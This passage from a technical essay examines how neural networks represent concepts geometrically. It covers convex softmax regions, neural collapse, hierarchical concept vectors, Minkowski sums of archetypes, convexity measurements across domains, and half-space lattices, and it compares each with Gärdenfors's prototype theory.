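where Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the queries q that actually occur. The formula looks like the Mahalanobis distance, but the scale comes from what the network does with the keys and not from how the keys happen to scatter. When Ω favours no direction it reduces, up to a constant factor, to straight-line distance, and if the keys also have equal lengths it ranks pairs as cosine similarity does. A prototype under such a distance would be central in terms of the network's own computation, a stronger claim than that it lies in the middle of a cloud of activations.

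## What network architecture and formal theories predict

At the output layer of a classifier, the network's own computation draws the boundaries between categories, so nobody has to choose a probe or a contrast set. The layer has a weight vector w_c and a number b_c for each label c, and it gives an activation h the score

s_c(h) = w_c·h + b_c

The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. A language model does the same, with one label for each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. The label with the highest score is always the most probable.

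### Convex regions at the output layer

The activations at which "robin" outscores one other label form a half-space. The region where "robin" outscores every other label is the intersection of these half-spaces, so it is convex for the same reason a Voronoi cell is. This holds for any weights, including those of an untrained network.

A graded version is also true. The probability of "robin" is at least p exactly when

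Σ exp(s_j − s_robin) ≤ 1/p − 1,

where the sum runs over all the other labels j. Along a straight line each score difference changes at a constant rate, so the graph of every term on the left is flat or curves upwards, and the same goes for their sum. Such a sum is never larger between two points than at both of them, so if the condition holds at two points it holds between them. Softmax labels thus meet Gärdenfors's convexity criterion at every level of confidence, and a network needs to learn nothing for this to happen.

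The regions are close relatives of Voronoi cells. We can rewrite the score as

s_c(h) = ½|h|² − ½|h − w_c|² + (½|w_c|² + b_c)

The first term is the same for every label, so the winner is the label whose weight vector is nearest to h after each label receives a bonus equal to the bracket at the end. If all the bonuses are equal, the weight vectors are the prototypes of ordinary Voronoi cells, but if they are unequal, a weight vector can lie outside its own region. For example, in one dimension with no b terms, three labels with weights 1, 2 and 3 have scores of 2, 4 and 6 at h = 2. The third label therefore wins at the second label's own weight, and the second label doesn't win at any other value of h either.

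Many language models have no bias terms (b), so doubling an activation doubles every score. The highest-scoring category stays the same, and its probability rises. Each category's region is therefore a cone that widens without limit from the origin, so it has no centre where a prototype could be.

The convexity guarantee applies only to single labels. Suppose an activation is one number h, and the scores are h for "robin", −h for "penguin" and 1 for "chair". The model labels activations above 1 "robin", those below −1 "penguin" and those in between "chair", so the bird region is split in two. In a language model, a concept such as "bird" covers many tokens, so softmax alone does not guarantee that its region is convex.

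Softmax does not guarantee convex regions in earlier layers, even for single labels, because nonlinear steps separate those layers from the output. For example, if an earlier layer holds a number x, a later layer computes its absolute value, and the output is "robin" whenever that value exceeds 1, then the robins form one interval at the later layer and two at the earlier one. Fel and colleagues point to a long line of work showing that networks built from the ReLU, a common nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero, divide their input space into convex pieces. The network computes a single linear function on each piece, but a category can spread over many pieces, so their convexity does not determine the category's shape. Researchers take most concept directions from middle layers, where the softmax guarantee does not apply.

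### Neural collapse

Training can bring the prototype and the boundary together. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) measured the last layer of image classifiers that kept training after they had stopped making errors on the training images. They found the same pattern, which they called neural collapse, across 480 networks covering three architectures and seven standard datasets.

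As training continues, the activations of all the training pictures in a class shrink towards their centroid. The centroids, measured from the average over all classes, approach equal lengths and equal angles to one another, as far apart as that allows. With C classes the cosine between any two is −1/(C − 1), which gives 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 for ten. The weight vectors approach the same arrangement and line up with the centroids:

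w_c ∝ μ_c − μ_G,

where μ_c is the centroid of class c and μ_G is the average over all classes. Finally, the network's choice of label converges to picking the class with the nearest centroid.

The perpendicular to the boundary between classes c and k is w_c − w_k, which is now proportional to the difference of means, μ_c − μ_k, because the scatter that made the best detector differ from that direction has nearly vanished. Each class's weight vector also points from the overall average towards the class's members. In this state, reading the vector as a location or as a perpendicular gives the same direction. Papyan and colleagues also note that each centroid sits centrally in its region.

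The collapse that produces this agreement also removes typicality. If every training picture of a bird has the same activation, a penguin is as close to the prototype as a robin. Differences in similarity between categories disappear too, since every class is equally far from every other. In a fully collapsed network with separate labels for robins, sparrows, penguins, toasters and trucks, the group of three birds has the same geometry as the group of robins, toasters and trucks, so a researcher could find an equally good direction for either group.

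### Collapse in language models

*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four conditions under which neural collapse is expected: the number of classes is at most one more than the number of dimensions, the classes have equal numbers of examples, similar inputs do not have different labels, and training continues past zero error towards zero loss. Language models meet none of them. Their classes are tokens. GPT-2 has about 50,000 and Llama 3.1 about 128,000, far more than the number of dimensions in either model. Some tokens are much more common than others. The same words can also precede different tokens. In the paper's set of children's stories, over half the sequences open with "Once upon a time", which is followed by a comma only three-quarters of the time. Training also usually stops after at most a few passes through the data.

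They trained language models of 3.4 million to 205 million parameters on these stories and compared 230 of them. The class centroid for a token was the average activation over all contexts that the token followed. In larger models with longer training, the scatter around each centroid shrank relative to the distances between centroids, and the network's predictions agreed more often with the nearest centroid. But the weight vectors did not line up with the centroids, and greater scale did not improve the alignment.

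A network can increasingly choose tokens as a prototype classifier would, even though its weight vectors don't point to the prototypes. This is possible because, with flat boundaries, many sets of prototypes yield similar labels. Among twenty-one models that differed only in the order of their training data, those that agreed more with nearest centroids still tended to predict new text better, so the agreement is more than a side effect of size. These models are small, however, and the result may not carry over to much larger ones.

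If training pushes all labels equally far apart, we also need to explain where meaning comes from. One source is overlap between the words that can follow different contexts. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) finds that when a context has several possible continuations, the factors that organise the geometry encode conceptual meaning. But most long contexts occur only once in training, with a single next word, so this overlap becomes rare.

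Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, deliberately removed the overlap. In their simplest artificial language, each input combined an arbitrary number, a variant of a colour and a variant of a shape, such as "768 dark-red small-circle". The correct output was one of eight labels, here "red circle". The labels carried no information that "red circle" is more similar to "red square" than to "blue star", yet early in training the activations grouped by shared colour and shape. With enough capacity and training time, this structure weakened and the network moved towards the symmetric arrangement, which does not reflect similarity. At that stage "red" has no special geometry at the last layer, although Zhao and colleagues found that meaningful structure can remain in earlier layers.

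Neural collapse theory predicts that the direction of a category's prototype and the perpendicular to the category's boundary coincide for the labels a network trains on, at the last layer, near the end of very long training. The theory therefore can't tell us how to interpret a direction for an unlabelled concept such as "red" or "factual".

### Concepts as vectors with a length

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, start from what a concept direction should do. They work at the last layer of a language model, where the probability that word y follows text x depends on the product of a text vector ℓ(x) and a word vector g(y). Adding the "animal" vector to ℓ(x) should make animal words more likely without changing anything that can vary independently of being an animal, such as whether the text is in French.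 It should also leave the odds of a mammal against a bird unchanged, since otherwise the vector would mix "animal" with "mammal".

The last requirement restricts the values v·g(y) can take. Adding a vector v to ℓ(x) changes the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" by v·(g(dog) − g(cat)). If that change is zero, v·g(dog) = v·g(cat). The same argument applies to every pair of animal words and every pair of non-animal words. With a suitable choice of origin, v·g(y) therefore equals the same positive constant for all animal words and zero for all others.

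On this theory, every animal word lies on one flat sheet and every other word lies on a parallel sheet through the origin. The animal vector is perpendicular to both. Park and colleagues set its length to the distance between the sheets, so its tip lies on the animal sheet at the point nearest the origin. The vector therefore has a location as well as a direction, but a typical animal need not be there, because the centroid of the animal words may lie elsewhere on the sheet. A perfect animal vector would carry no information about typicality, because all animal words would score equally on it. Park and colleagues expect training to produce imperfect vectors, with the scores of real words scattered a little around the values for animals and for other words.

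Because these vectors have lengths, adding and subtracting them is meaningful. Park and colleagues define the representation of a category such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish} as the polytope (a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or a pyramid) whose corners are the vectors for those four kinds. They prove that if a model can assign any combination of probabilities to mutually exclusive alternatives, the shape is a simplex, the simplest polytope with that many corners. With three alternatives, it is a triangle. If the three vectors lay on one line, changing the probability of one alternative by moving along that line would also change the odds between the other two. The polytope's corners represent kinds of animal, so it differs from Gärdenfors's region of individual animals.

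Hierarchy becomes a matter of right angles. Every animal word has the same product with the animal vector, so adding that vector cannot favour mammals over birds, and it must be perpendicular to the vector from one to the other. It must also be perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "mammal". For example, the vectors could be

animal = (3, 0, 0), mammal = (3, 4, 0), bird = (3, 0, 4).

The mammal vector is the animal vector, of length 3, plus a perpendicular step of length 4. Its length is therefore 5, so more specific concepts have longer vectors. "Mammal" and "bird" share the animal part, which gives them a cosine of 0.36. "The bird direction" could mean (3, 0, 4), which separates birds from things in general, or (0, 0, 4), the step from animal to bird. Park and colleagues suggest that sparse autoencoders may have trouble disentangling "animal", "mammal" and "bird" because the full vectors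 overlap so much, whereas the steps are perpendicular.

Whether two directions are at right angles depends on the coordinates. Park and colleagues choose theirs by whitening the word vectors, and they apply the inverse change to the text vectors so that the model's predictions stay the same. The predicted right angles do not appear in the model's original coordinates.

### Tests on WordNet

To test the theory, Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. They kept the 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a language model with 2,048 dimensions and 256,000 tokens. For each concept, they estimated a vector from 70% of its words and scored the other 30%. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of the concept and 0 for nonmembers.

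The held-out members scored close to 1 on average, and random words scored close to 0. After the word vectors were randomly shuffled, held-out members also scored close to 0. Results for a larger model, LLaMA-3-8B, were similar. The estimate uses the covariance within the category, much as the best linear probe does. When Park and colleagues used the plain centroid as the vector instead, members' scores varied more. The vector that best fits their theory is therefore more like a filter than an average member.

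They also added the vector from "plant" to "animal" to the model's text vectors. This raised the log-odds of an animal word against a plant word by 5.1 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. The log-odds of a reptile against a mammal changed by only −0.06 on average, but the change varied between pairs. Its standard deviation was 1.2, enough to multiply or divide the odds for a particular pair by more than three. This suggests that Gemma does not represent all animal words as equally "animal", and the differences could reflect typicality.

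This test provides limited additional evidence because it measures the same geometry as the scores. At the last layer, the change in log-odds is the dot product of the added vector and the difference between two word vectors, whatever the text. Park and colleagues also estimated the vectors for this test from all the words, with none held out.

### Would any categories pass?

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* applied the same code to categories that should not have this structure. One set was emotions, where joy and sadness should presumably point in opposite directions. Another was nonsense categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". Both sets showed similar right angles, and the nonsense categories formed simplices as animals do. Random word vectors from an untrained model gave the same pictures.

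This happens because whitening makes word vectors closer to perpendicular. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make them exactly perpendicular. Suppose the vocabulary is the letters a to f, with perpendicular vectors of length 1. Suppose also that a, b and c are called "bleggs", and that a is a special kind of blegg called a "lant". By Park and colleagues' definition, the blegg vector is (a + b + c)/3 and the lant vector is a. The blegg vector's dot products with itself and with a are both 1/3, so it is perpendicular to the step from "blegg" to "lant", and the theorem holds even though the hierarchy is made up.

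The blegg vector is both the centroid of the bleggs and perpendicular to a flat boundary between bleggs and rubes. A vector can therefore fit both the prototype and boundary descriptions even when the category is meaningless.

Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so its word vectors cannot all be perpendicular. But random directions in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with cosines typically within about 0.02 of zero. Random points also form simplices easily. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and in so many dimensions much larger sets form simplices just as easily.

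The result for joy and sadness is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because the theory doesn't require opposites to have opposite vectors. The same text can make words for both joy and sadness more likely. The nonsense categories are a more serious problem for the theory.

In a later version, Park and colleagues added controls, including one that replaced each concept's parent with a random concept. The right angles then disappeared. Lee and colleagues regard this contrast as largely trivial. A random parent r is nearly perpendicular to the child v, so (v − r)·r is about −|r|² rather than zero. If r and v have equal length, the cosine between v − r and r would be about −0.7 even in a model that had learned nothing.

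The control with shuffled word vectors at first supported the critics, because the right angles survived the shuffle. Park and colleagues traced this to set inclusion, because the words for "mammal" are also words for "animal". They then estimated each concept from an independent 70% sample of its words, so that some of the mammal words no longer appeared in the animal sample. The cosines moved away from zero, to around −0.2, with the shuffled vectors but stayed near zero with the original ones. Park and colleagues argued that semantic hierarchy therefore produces the right angles, beyond any effect of high dimensionality and set inclusion.

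This is the best reply, but it supports a narrower claim. The step from parent to child is perpendicular to the parent vector exactly when the child vector scores 1 on the parent's scale. For random perpendicular words and plain averages, that score equals the share of the child's words that are also in the parent's sample. It is 1 when all of them are, and about 0.7 when the samples are independent. In the trained model, the score stays near 1 because mammal words outside the animal sample still score as animals. The control thus confirms the earlier finding that concept vectors generalise to held-out words. This generalisation is evidence of learned categories, and random vectors do not reproduce it, but the right angles and simplices add little further evidence.

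The theory also depends on the link between text and word vectors at the last layer, and Park and colleagues leave the geometry of internal layers open. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that their method needs concepts with single-token names, so it cannot cover facts such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player. The paper's alternative method learns a map from a member's representation at an earlier layer to its parent concept's representation at a later one. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the hierarchical geometry to the statistics of which words appear together.

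### Sums of convex hulls

For internal layers, Fel and colleagues base their Minkowski representation hypothesis on the attention mechanism. An attention head computes a value vector for each token, or for each patch in an image network, and a set of attention weights. Softmax produces the weights, so they are positive and sum to 1. The head's output is the average of the value vectors with those weights:

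y = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α_m v_m

Such an average always lies in the convex hull of the value vectors, the smallest convex set that contains them all. With three value vectors, the output lies in the triangle they form.

A layer applies a linear map to the output of each of its heads, which turns one convex hull into another, and adds the results. The combined output therefore always lies in the Minkowski sum of the resulting hulls, which is the set of all sums of one point from each hull. This gives the hypothesis its name. For example, the Minkowski sum of a horizontal and a vertical line segment is a rectangle, and the sum of a triangle and a segment that sticks out of its plane is a prism. Fel and colleagues prove that the output can reach essentially every point of the Minkowski sum if each head can produce any mixture of weights. The heads also have to vary independently. If the two heads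 in the rectangle example always used matching weights, their combined output would cover only the rectangle's diagonal.

The hypothesis generalises this to whole activations. It divides a large set of archetypes into groups called tiles, each with its own convex hull. An activation is then

x = (a mixture from one tile) + (a mixture from another tile) + … ,

where the weights in each mixture are at least zero and sum to 1, and only a few tiles take part. In Fel and colleagues' example, a patch that shows a rabbit combines a mixture from an animal tile, another from a tile for left, centre and right, and a third from a tile for foreground and background. A sparse autoencoder's coefficients can grow without limit. Here more "rabbit" means less of the other animals, and the weight stops at 1.

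The proof doesn't establish the full hypothesis. The corners in the proof are the value vectors of a particular image, so they change from one image to the next, and the argument doesn't show that any of them represents "rabbit". The proof also covers only the output of the attention heads. A transformer layer adds this output to the activation it received and then applies a nonlinear network, which can make a convex set nonconvex. Even if the hypothesis is true, inputs that use different tiles fall in different sums, and a union of convex sets need not be convex.

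### Tests on DINOv2

Fel and colleagues looked for signs of this geometry in the last layer of DINOv2, using ImageNet images. They compared two kinds of path between patch activations. Straight lines soon moved away from any real activation, while paths that hopped between neighbouring activations stayed close to the data throughout. Fel and colleagues interpret the second kind as walks along the faces of polytopes.

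This result only weakly supports convexity. A Minkowski sum of convex sets is convex, so a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. The result therefore fits the hypothesis only with a further assumption, for example that activations lie only on the faces of the sum, or that they lie in several sums. A curved surface with no corners would give the same result, and a path made of hops between real activations will almost inevitably stay close to them.

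Fel and colleagues also applied archetypal analysis, which reconstructs every activation as a mixture of a few archetypes that are themselves mixtures of activations. This corresponds to the hypothesis with a single tile. With about 10 archetypes per image, the method reconstructed the image's patches with less error than the sparse autoencoder did. This is impressive because every reconstruction has to lie within the hull of the data. But the archetypes were fitted to each image separately, while the autoencoder uses one dictionary for all images. Mixtures of 10 points also span at most nine dimensions, so the best flat nine-dimensional surface would reconstruct the patches at least as well. The low error may largely be due to the patches of one image occupying few dimensions, which Fel and colleagues had already found by other means.

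The last test examined which archetypes occur together. After clustering, they formed blocks that tended to be active at the same time, as would be expected from tiles. But clustering puts items that occur together next to each other, so it tends to show some blocks whether or not there are tiles. Fel and colleagues call all three results preliminary and say that other geometries could produce the same patterns.

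DINOv2 may also be an unusually favourable case for finding mixtures of landmarks, because landmarks are part of its training task. It learns to match another network's scores over 128,000 learned prototypes for whole images and another 128,000 for hidden patches. A small nonlinear network computes the scores from the activations Fel and colleagues studied, so convex softmax regions need not correspond to convex regions of those activations. Training of this kind could still encourage mixtures of landmarks. A language model that predicts words from a vocabulary need not develop the same structure.

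### Recovering the parts of a sum

If the hypothesis is true, a layer's activations do not determine which tiles produced them. Fel and colleagues prove that a Minkowski sum generally has many decompositions. A regular hexagon, for example, is the sum of three line segments, one parallel to each pair of opposite sides, but also of two triangles, one upside down relative to the other. Someone who sees only the hexagon cannot tell whether the network combines three concepts with two extremes each or two concepts with three extremes each.

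More data from the same layer would sharpen the outline of the hexagon but wouldn't show which decomposition is right. How often activations occur in each part of the hexagon might favour one decomposition, but only with extra assumptions about how the network uses its concepts. Fel and colleagues suggest looking at the computation that produced the sum, because the attention weights and the activations of earlier layers record some of what each head contributed.

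The same problem affects single archetypes. In the rabbit example, every activation that contains a rabbit also contains a position and a depth, so no activation equals the rabbit archetype. A corner of the whole shape is the sum of one corner from each tile, such as a pure rabbit at the far left of the foreground.

### Archetypes and average members

Fel and colleagues give archetypes the role that prototypes have in Gärdenfors's theory, and describe his prototypes as focal and often extreme points. Under Criterion P, however, the prototype is the centroid of the region, which can be far from the archetype. Suppose the weight on the rabbit archetype ranges from 0.6 to 1 among patches that show rabbits, with an average of 0.8. The centroid of these patches is then at 0.8, while the archetype, the point least mixed with other animals, is at 1, where there may be hardly any rabbit patches.

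Averaging activations will not find such an archetype, because an average of different points cannot be a corner. Searching for the point with the highest linear score can find one, but several directions can lead to the same corner. Moving an activation towards the archetype should strengthen the concept until the activation reaches it, but not beyond that point.

Psychological evidence on typicality doesn't clearly favour the centroid over the corner. Rosch and Mervis found that typical items share many attributes with other members of their category, which suggests a central point. But they also found that these items share few attributes with other categories, which suggests a point as far as possible from the neighbouring categories, closer to an archetype.

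## Measurements of category shape in trained networks

Softmax guarantees convex regions only at the last layer, so the shape of categories in earlier layers has to be measured. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues devised two tests in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) and applied them to networks for images, text, speech, body movement and blood cells.

### Two tests of convexity

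Both tests use the labels the network itself assigns. A network pretrained on unlabelled data assigns none, so Tětková and colleagues trained one linear layer with softmax on top of it, without changing the rest of the network. An activation in an earlier layer counts as "goldfish" if the remaining layers classify it as "goldfish".

To test Euclidean convexity, the experimenters take two inputs that the network labels "goldfish" and mark 10 evenly spaced points on the straight line between their activations. They run each point through the rest of the network, and the pair's score is the share of points that the network still labels "goldfish". A class's score is the average over many pairs.

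The graph convexity test uses only activations from real inputs, because activations may lie on a curved surface. In that case, a straight line between two activations crosses areas that no input reaches, as Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2. The experimenters link each activation to its 10 nearest neighbours and find the shortest path along these links from one goldfish image to another. The score is the share of intermediate activations that the network also labels "goldfish". Two images with a direct link score 1, and two with no path between them score 0.

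A category can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a flat boundary separates birds from everything else, with flying birds in one clump, flightless birds in another, and none in between. A straight line from a robin to a penguin never crosses the boundary, so the Euclidean score is 1. But if other animals fill a band just across the boundary, the shortest path in the graph from the robin to the penguin passes through them, which lowers the graph score. If instead the birds form a horseshoe around an empty area that the network would label "fish", the shortest path between the two tips follows the horseshoe, so the graph score is 1. The straight line between the tips crosses the "fish" area, which lowers the Euclidean score.

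Only the Euclidean test addresses Gärdenfors's thesis. A horseshoe-shaped bird category passes the graph test, even though its centroid lies in the empty middle, where the network would not classify a point as a bird. A high graph score requires only that members form chains of close neighbours, so it fits the exemplar account as well as the prototype view.

### Results in five domains

Tětková and colleagues measured each network twice, once as pretrained and once after fine-tuning, in which they trained the network further on labelled examples.

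| Domain | Network | Labels | Graph score with random labels | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | data2vec | 1,000 ImageNet classes | 0.1% | 47% | 84% |
| Movement | ResNet for wrist sensors | 4 levels of activity | 25% | 72% | 77% |
| Speech | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 spoken digits | 9% | 64% | 99.9% |
| Text | RoBERTa | 20 newsgroup topics | 5% | 60% | 69% |
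| Blood cells | I-JEPA | 8 cell types | 13% | 85% | 94% |

In all five domains, the graph scores were well above those for randomly assigned labels, which are about one divided by the number of classes. Convexity generally increased from layer to layer and with fine-tuning. In the pretrained movement network, for instance, Euclidean convexity rose from about 80% at the first layer measured to 100% at the last. In RoBERTa before fine-tuning, however, graph convexity stayed roughly level throughout, while Euclidean convexity rose steeply in the second half of the network.

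Softmax guarantees the 100% score at the last layer, so that score is not an empirical finding. The graph score has no such guarantee. For blood cells, it was 78.4% at the last layer before fine-tuning and 98.9% after. Tětková and colleagues suggest that regions with a low graph score at the last layer contain separate clusters, like the flying and flightless birds described above.

The guarantee also covers only the labels that the network assigns, not the true ones. Before fine-tuning, the classifier on the image network labeled less than half of the test pictures correctly, so most of their activations lay in the region of a wrong class. The activations that the network labels "goldfish" can therefore form a convex set even if the activations for pictures of actual goldfish are scattered over many regions.

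In the graph test, any network that puts similar pictures near one another will score better than random labels, whatever shape its categories have. The Euclidean scores are also easier to achieve than they look, because points close to either end of a line will almost certainly keep the label. An average of 80% could mean that every line leaves the region at its middle two points.

Euclidean convexity could also rise across layers because later layers have fewer nonlinear steps between them and the output. When no nonlinear steps remain, the region must be convex. We would therefore expect some rise even in a network that had learned nothing about categories. A trained classifier on top of an untrained network would be a better baseline than random labels, because it would show how much of the convexity comes from the architecture. The effect of fine-tuning is better evidence that learning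 matters, since the layers and architecture being compared are the same. This effect also fits neural collapse, in which training on labels draws the activations of each label together.

### Convexity and later accuracy

Gärdenfors argued that convex concepts are easier to learn from a few examples. Tětková and colleagues looked for a similar effect in neural networks by comparing each class's convexity before fine-tuning with its recall (the share of its members classified correctly) afterwards. The correlation was 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity, so each score accounts for only about 5 or 6% of the variation in recall between classes. The two scores correlated with each other at 0.57.

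The work appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025. In the university's announcement, *Peeking inside AI brains*, Jensen (2025) summarised it by saying that more convex regions make a model learn a given task better. The supplement to the published version, *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2025), supports a more modest claim. A straight-line fit from graph convexity to recall explained 7% of the variation among the 1,000 image classes, 12% among newsgroup topics, 18% among blood cells and under 1% among spoken digits, where nearly perfect accuracy left little to explain. It explained 69% for movement, but there were only four classes. The figure for all domains together was 27%, but part of this may reflect differences between the tasks, because they have different numbers of classes and the convexity score depends on that number.

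With 1,000 image classes, even a weak correlation is unlikely to be due to chance. However, it does not establish the claim about learning from few examples, because fine-tuning used thousands of them, such as 10,000 newsgroup posts. A class that looks unlike all the others would also probably have both a high convexity score and high accuracy, without one causing the other.

The supplement contains some evidence that graph convexity may mostly measure how well categories are separated, and less how they are shaped. In one test, 5,000 images were grouped using 24 variants of clustering methods, and the clusters were scored for graph convexity. Across the 24 groupings, convexity had a correlation of 0.86 with the silhouette coefficient, a standard measure of how much closer points are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. Its correlations with three estimates of the number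 of dimensions a class occupies were all below 0.1 in absolute value. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) reports that convexity in image networks also correlates with agreement with human behaviour, but this correlation may also reflect how well the categories are separated.

### Does convexity depend on the choice of space?

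Philosophers have disputed whether convexity is a property of concepts or only of the space chosen to represent them. Deriving convex regions from prototypes requires straight-line distance, measured the same way for every category. Hernández Conde argues that nothing guarantees human concepts meet this requirement, and that every argument for convexity rests on a controversial assumption of this kind.

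Assigning each point to its nearest prototype can produce a non-convex category region under city-block distance, which adds up the differences on each dimension. Suppose the bird prototype is at (0, 0) and the fish prototype is at (2, 1). The point (0, 3) is 3 from the bird prototype and 4 from the fish prototype, and (1.4, 0) is 1.4 from the bird prototype and 1.6 from the fish prototype, so both are classified as birds. Their midpoint, (0.7, 1.5), is 2.2 from the bird prototype and 1.8 from the fish prototype, so it is classified as a fish and the bird region is not convex.

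The bird region in this example is still star-shaped, as regions based on city-block distance always are, and Bechberger and Kühnberger require only that a concept's region be star-shaped. Hernández Conde adds that two properties can each have a convex region while the combinations that occur form a non-convex one. For example, the sizes and the weights found in some species may each form an unbroken range, while the combinations of size and weight lie along a curve.

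Gärdenfors has answered that convexity was never meant to follow from prototype theory. He accepts that prototypes alone give reason to expect only star shapes, and proposes convexity as a stronger, empirical hypothesis. On this view, a long list of possible counterexamples counts in the hypothesis's favour because it shows how much the hypothesis rules out. *Spaces in the Brain* lists colours, tastes and vowels as categories that are remarkably regular with respect to convexity. These are favourable cases, however, because each belongs to a single domain of perception. "Bird" combines shape, size, movement and song, and the right space for it is much less clear.

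An empirical hypothesis about shape also has to be tested in a space that wasn't chosen to fit it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the predicate "grue" for things that are green before a certain date and blue after it. In a space of hue and time, grue things occupy two blocks at opposite corners, so they don't form a convex set. But if we redraw the hue axis so that green and blue swap places on that date, grue becomes one block and green splits into two. Gärdenfors excludes the redrawn space because its dimensions are not natural. That is reasonable, but convexity was supposed to separate natural concepts from ones like grue, and much of that separation then depends on the choice of dimensions.

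Context can change distances as well. *What Homophones Say about Words*, a study of convexity in word meanings, gives the example of a Ferrari, which is more like a Volkswagen Beetle than a diamond until one considers price. But the study proposes that some dimensions, such as whether a thing is animate, may be privileged and more stable across contexts.

There is less freedom in choosing the space to test in a network, because each layer takes the previous layer's activations as they are. The Euclidean test of convexity uses only straight lines in that space, not distances, so its result is the same after any affine change of coordinates. A nonlinear change can alter the result, and successive layers differ by such changes, so whether "goldfish" is convex is well defined only for a specified layer.

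The objection about distance applies more strongly to the graph test, although that test handles curved data better. Tětková and colleagues prove that its scores don't change under shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. But stretching a single coordinate, for example by changing its units, can change which activations are nearest neighbours, and so can change the scores.

### Concepts as intersections of half-spaces

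Convexity tests describe the whole region of a label without saying which directions bound it. In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), Xiong builds regions out of concept directions. Where Park and colleagues estimate a category's vector from its member words, Xiong starts from attributes such as "can fly" or "lays eggs". Each attribute m has a direction d_m and a threshold τ_m, which define a half-space, and a concept is the set of points that satisfy all its attributes:

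R = { v : v·d_m ≥ τ_m for every attribute m of the concept }

A concept can be represented as the region on the positive side of all its attributes. Birds of prey, for example, are the points on the positive side of both "can fly" and "can hunt". Adding attributes shrinks the region, so a specific concept lies inside a more general one, and the concepts form a lattice. Any such region is convex, like a Voronoi cell.

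Rosch and Mervis's results count against a strict version of this view. A bird region that required "can fly" would exclude penguins. Rosch and Mervis also found categories whose members share no common attribute, which would leave no attributes to intersect. Xiong therefore replaces the sharp thresholds with graded ones, so an item can satisfy an attribute to some degree.

To see whether language models have such half-spaces, Xiong took five domains from WordNet: animals, plants, food, events and cognition. They range from 1,009 items with 60 attributes (events) to 7,704 items with 145 attributes (plants). The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. For each attribute, Xiong computed the centroid μ₊ and covariance Σ₊ of the items that have it, and μ₋ and Σ₋ for those that lack it. The direction was

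d = (Σ₊ + Σ₋ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

with λ a small constant for numerical stability, and the threshold was halfway between the average scores of the two groups.

This method predicted the attributes of animals with an F1 score of 82.5 in Llama, 83.2 in Gemma and 81.8 in Mistral. F1 combines the share of positive answers that are right with the share of true cases found, here on a scale of 0 to 100. Random directions scored about 45. A "mean" baseline scored 63.7 in Llama, 50.1 in Gemma and 62.0 in Mistral. The gap between the method and the mean baseline was much smaller in some other domains, such as cognition in Llama, where the method scored 75.0 and the baseline 68.4.

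The winning method's gain over the mean baseline shows that covariance matters, but it is not evidence against prototypes with a suitable distance. Xiong says only that the baseline is based on centroids, without giving its formula, but presumably it compares items with averages and ignores how the activations scatter. The winning method also uses averages. Because of the equivalence between Mahalanobis prototypes and linear discriminants, it amounts to choosing the nearer of μ₊ and μ₋, with distances scaled by the matrix in its formula.

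The differences between models support the same conclusion. On animals, the three models score within 1.4 points of each other with the discriminant directions, so they seem to carry about the same linear information, but their scores with the mean baseline vary by almost 14 points. If a few coordinates of Gemma's activations vary far more than the rest, they would dominate any straight-line distance, but a rule that rescales by the covariance would be unaffected.

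However, these are prototypes of attributes rather than categories. "Can fly" has a centroid on each side of its boundary, but the region for "bird" is an intersection of several half-spaces and need not have a centre. Xiong proves that if the attribute directions are linearly independent, shifting all the activations by a suitable vector makes every boundary pass through the origin. The region is then a cone that extends without limit, like the regions of a softmax layer without bias terms.

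Xiong's theory is about regions, but the test of it represents each concept with a central point instead of a cone. This point is the concept's profile, a list of its average scores on all the attributes. Each score is a dot product v·d, so the average score equals the score of the average v, and the profile is the centroid of the concept's activations, expressed as its position along the attribute directions. To decide whether dogs are animals, Xiong checks whether the profile for "dog" is high on the attributes that are prominent in the profile for "animal". With discriminant directions, these comparisons recovered the WordNet hierarchy with F1 scores up to 77.1, against 66.7 for the mean baseline in the same case. They beat the baseline in every case except plants in Mistral, where the baseline scored 60.5 and they scored 57.1.

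The same is true of Xiong's method for combining concepts. The intersection of "eagle" and "falcon" should contain whatever has the attributes of both, and the highest-ranked terms include hawk, osprey and kestrel. For "horse" and "zebra" they include pony, stallion and foal. No pony is a zebra, so the method is finding things that resemble one or both concepts rather than members of their intersection.

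Two choices in the experiment probably make the half-spaces look cleaner than they are. Xiong had another language model, GPT-4o, list the attributes and decide which items have them, so the scores measure agreement between models that learned from similar text, and shared mistakes count as successes. Each item's vector is also an average over its synonyms and over the tokens of each name, so German shepherd, alsatian and German police dog become one point. This averaging removes much of the scatter that single activations would have, and a probe applied to one token in running text might do considerably worse.

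### Centroids and remembered examples

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, applying a prototype rule and an exemplar rule to the same activations from the language model LLaMA3-70B. They showed the model some definitions, each followed by an arrow and the word defined, then a new definition followed by an arrow. They used the activation at that last arrow, just before the model names the word, as the model's representation of the concept. The concepts came from THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects that people have sorted into categories such as animals and food.

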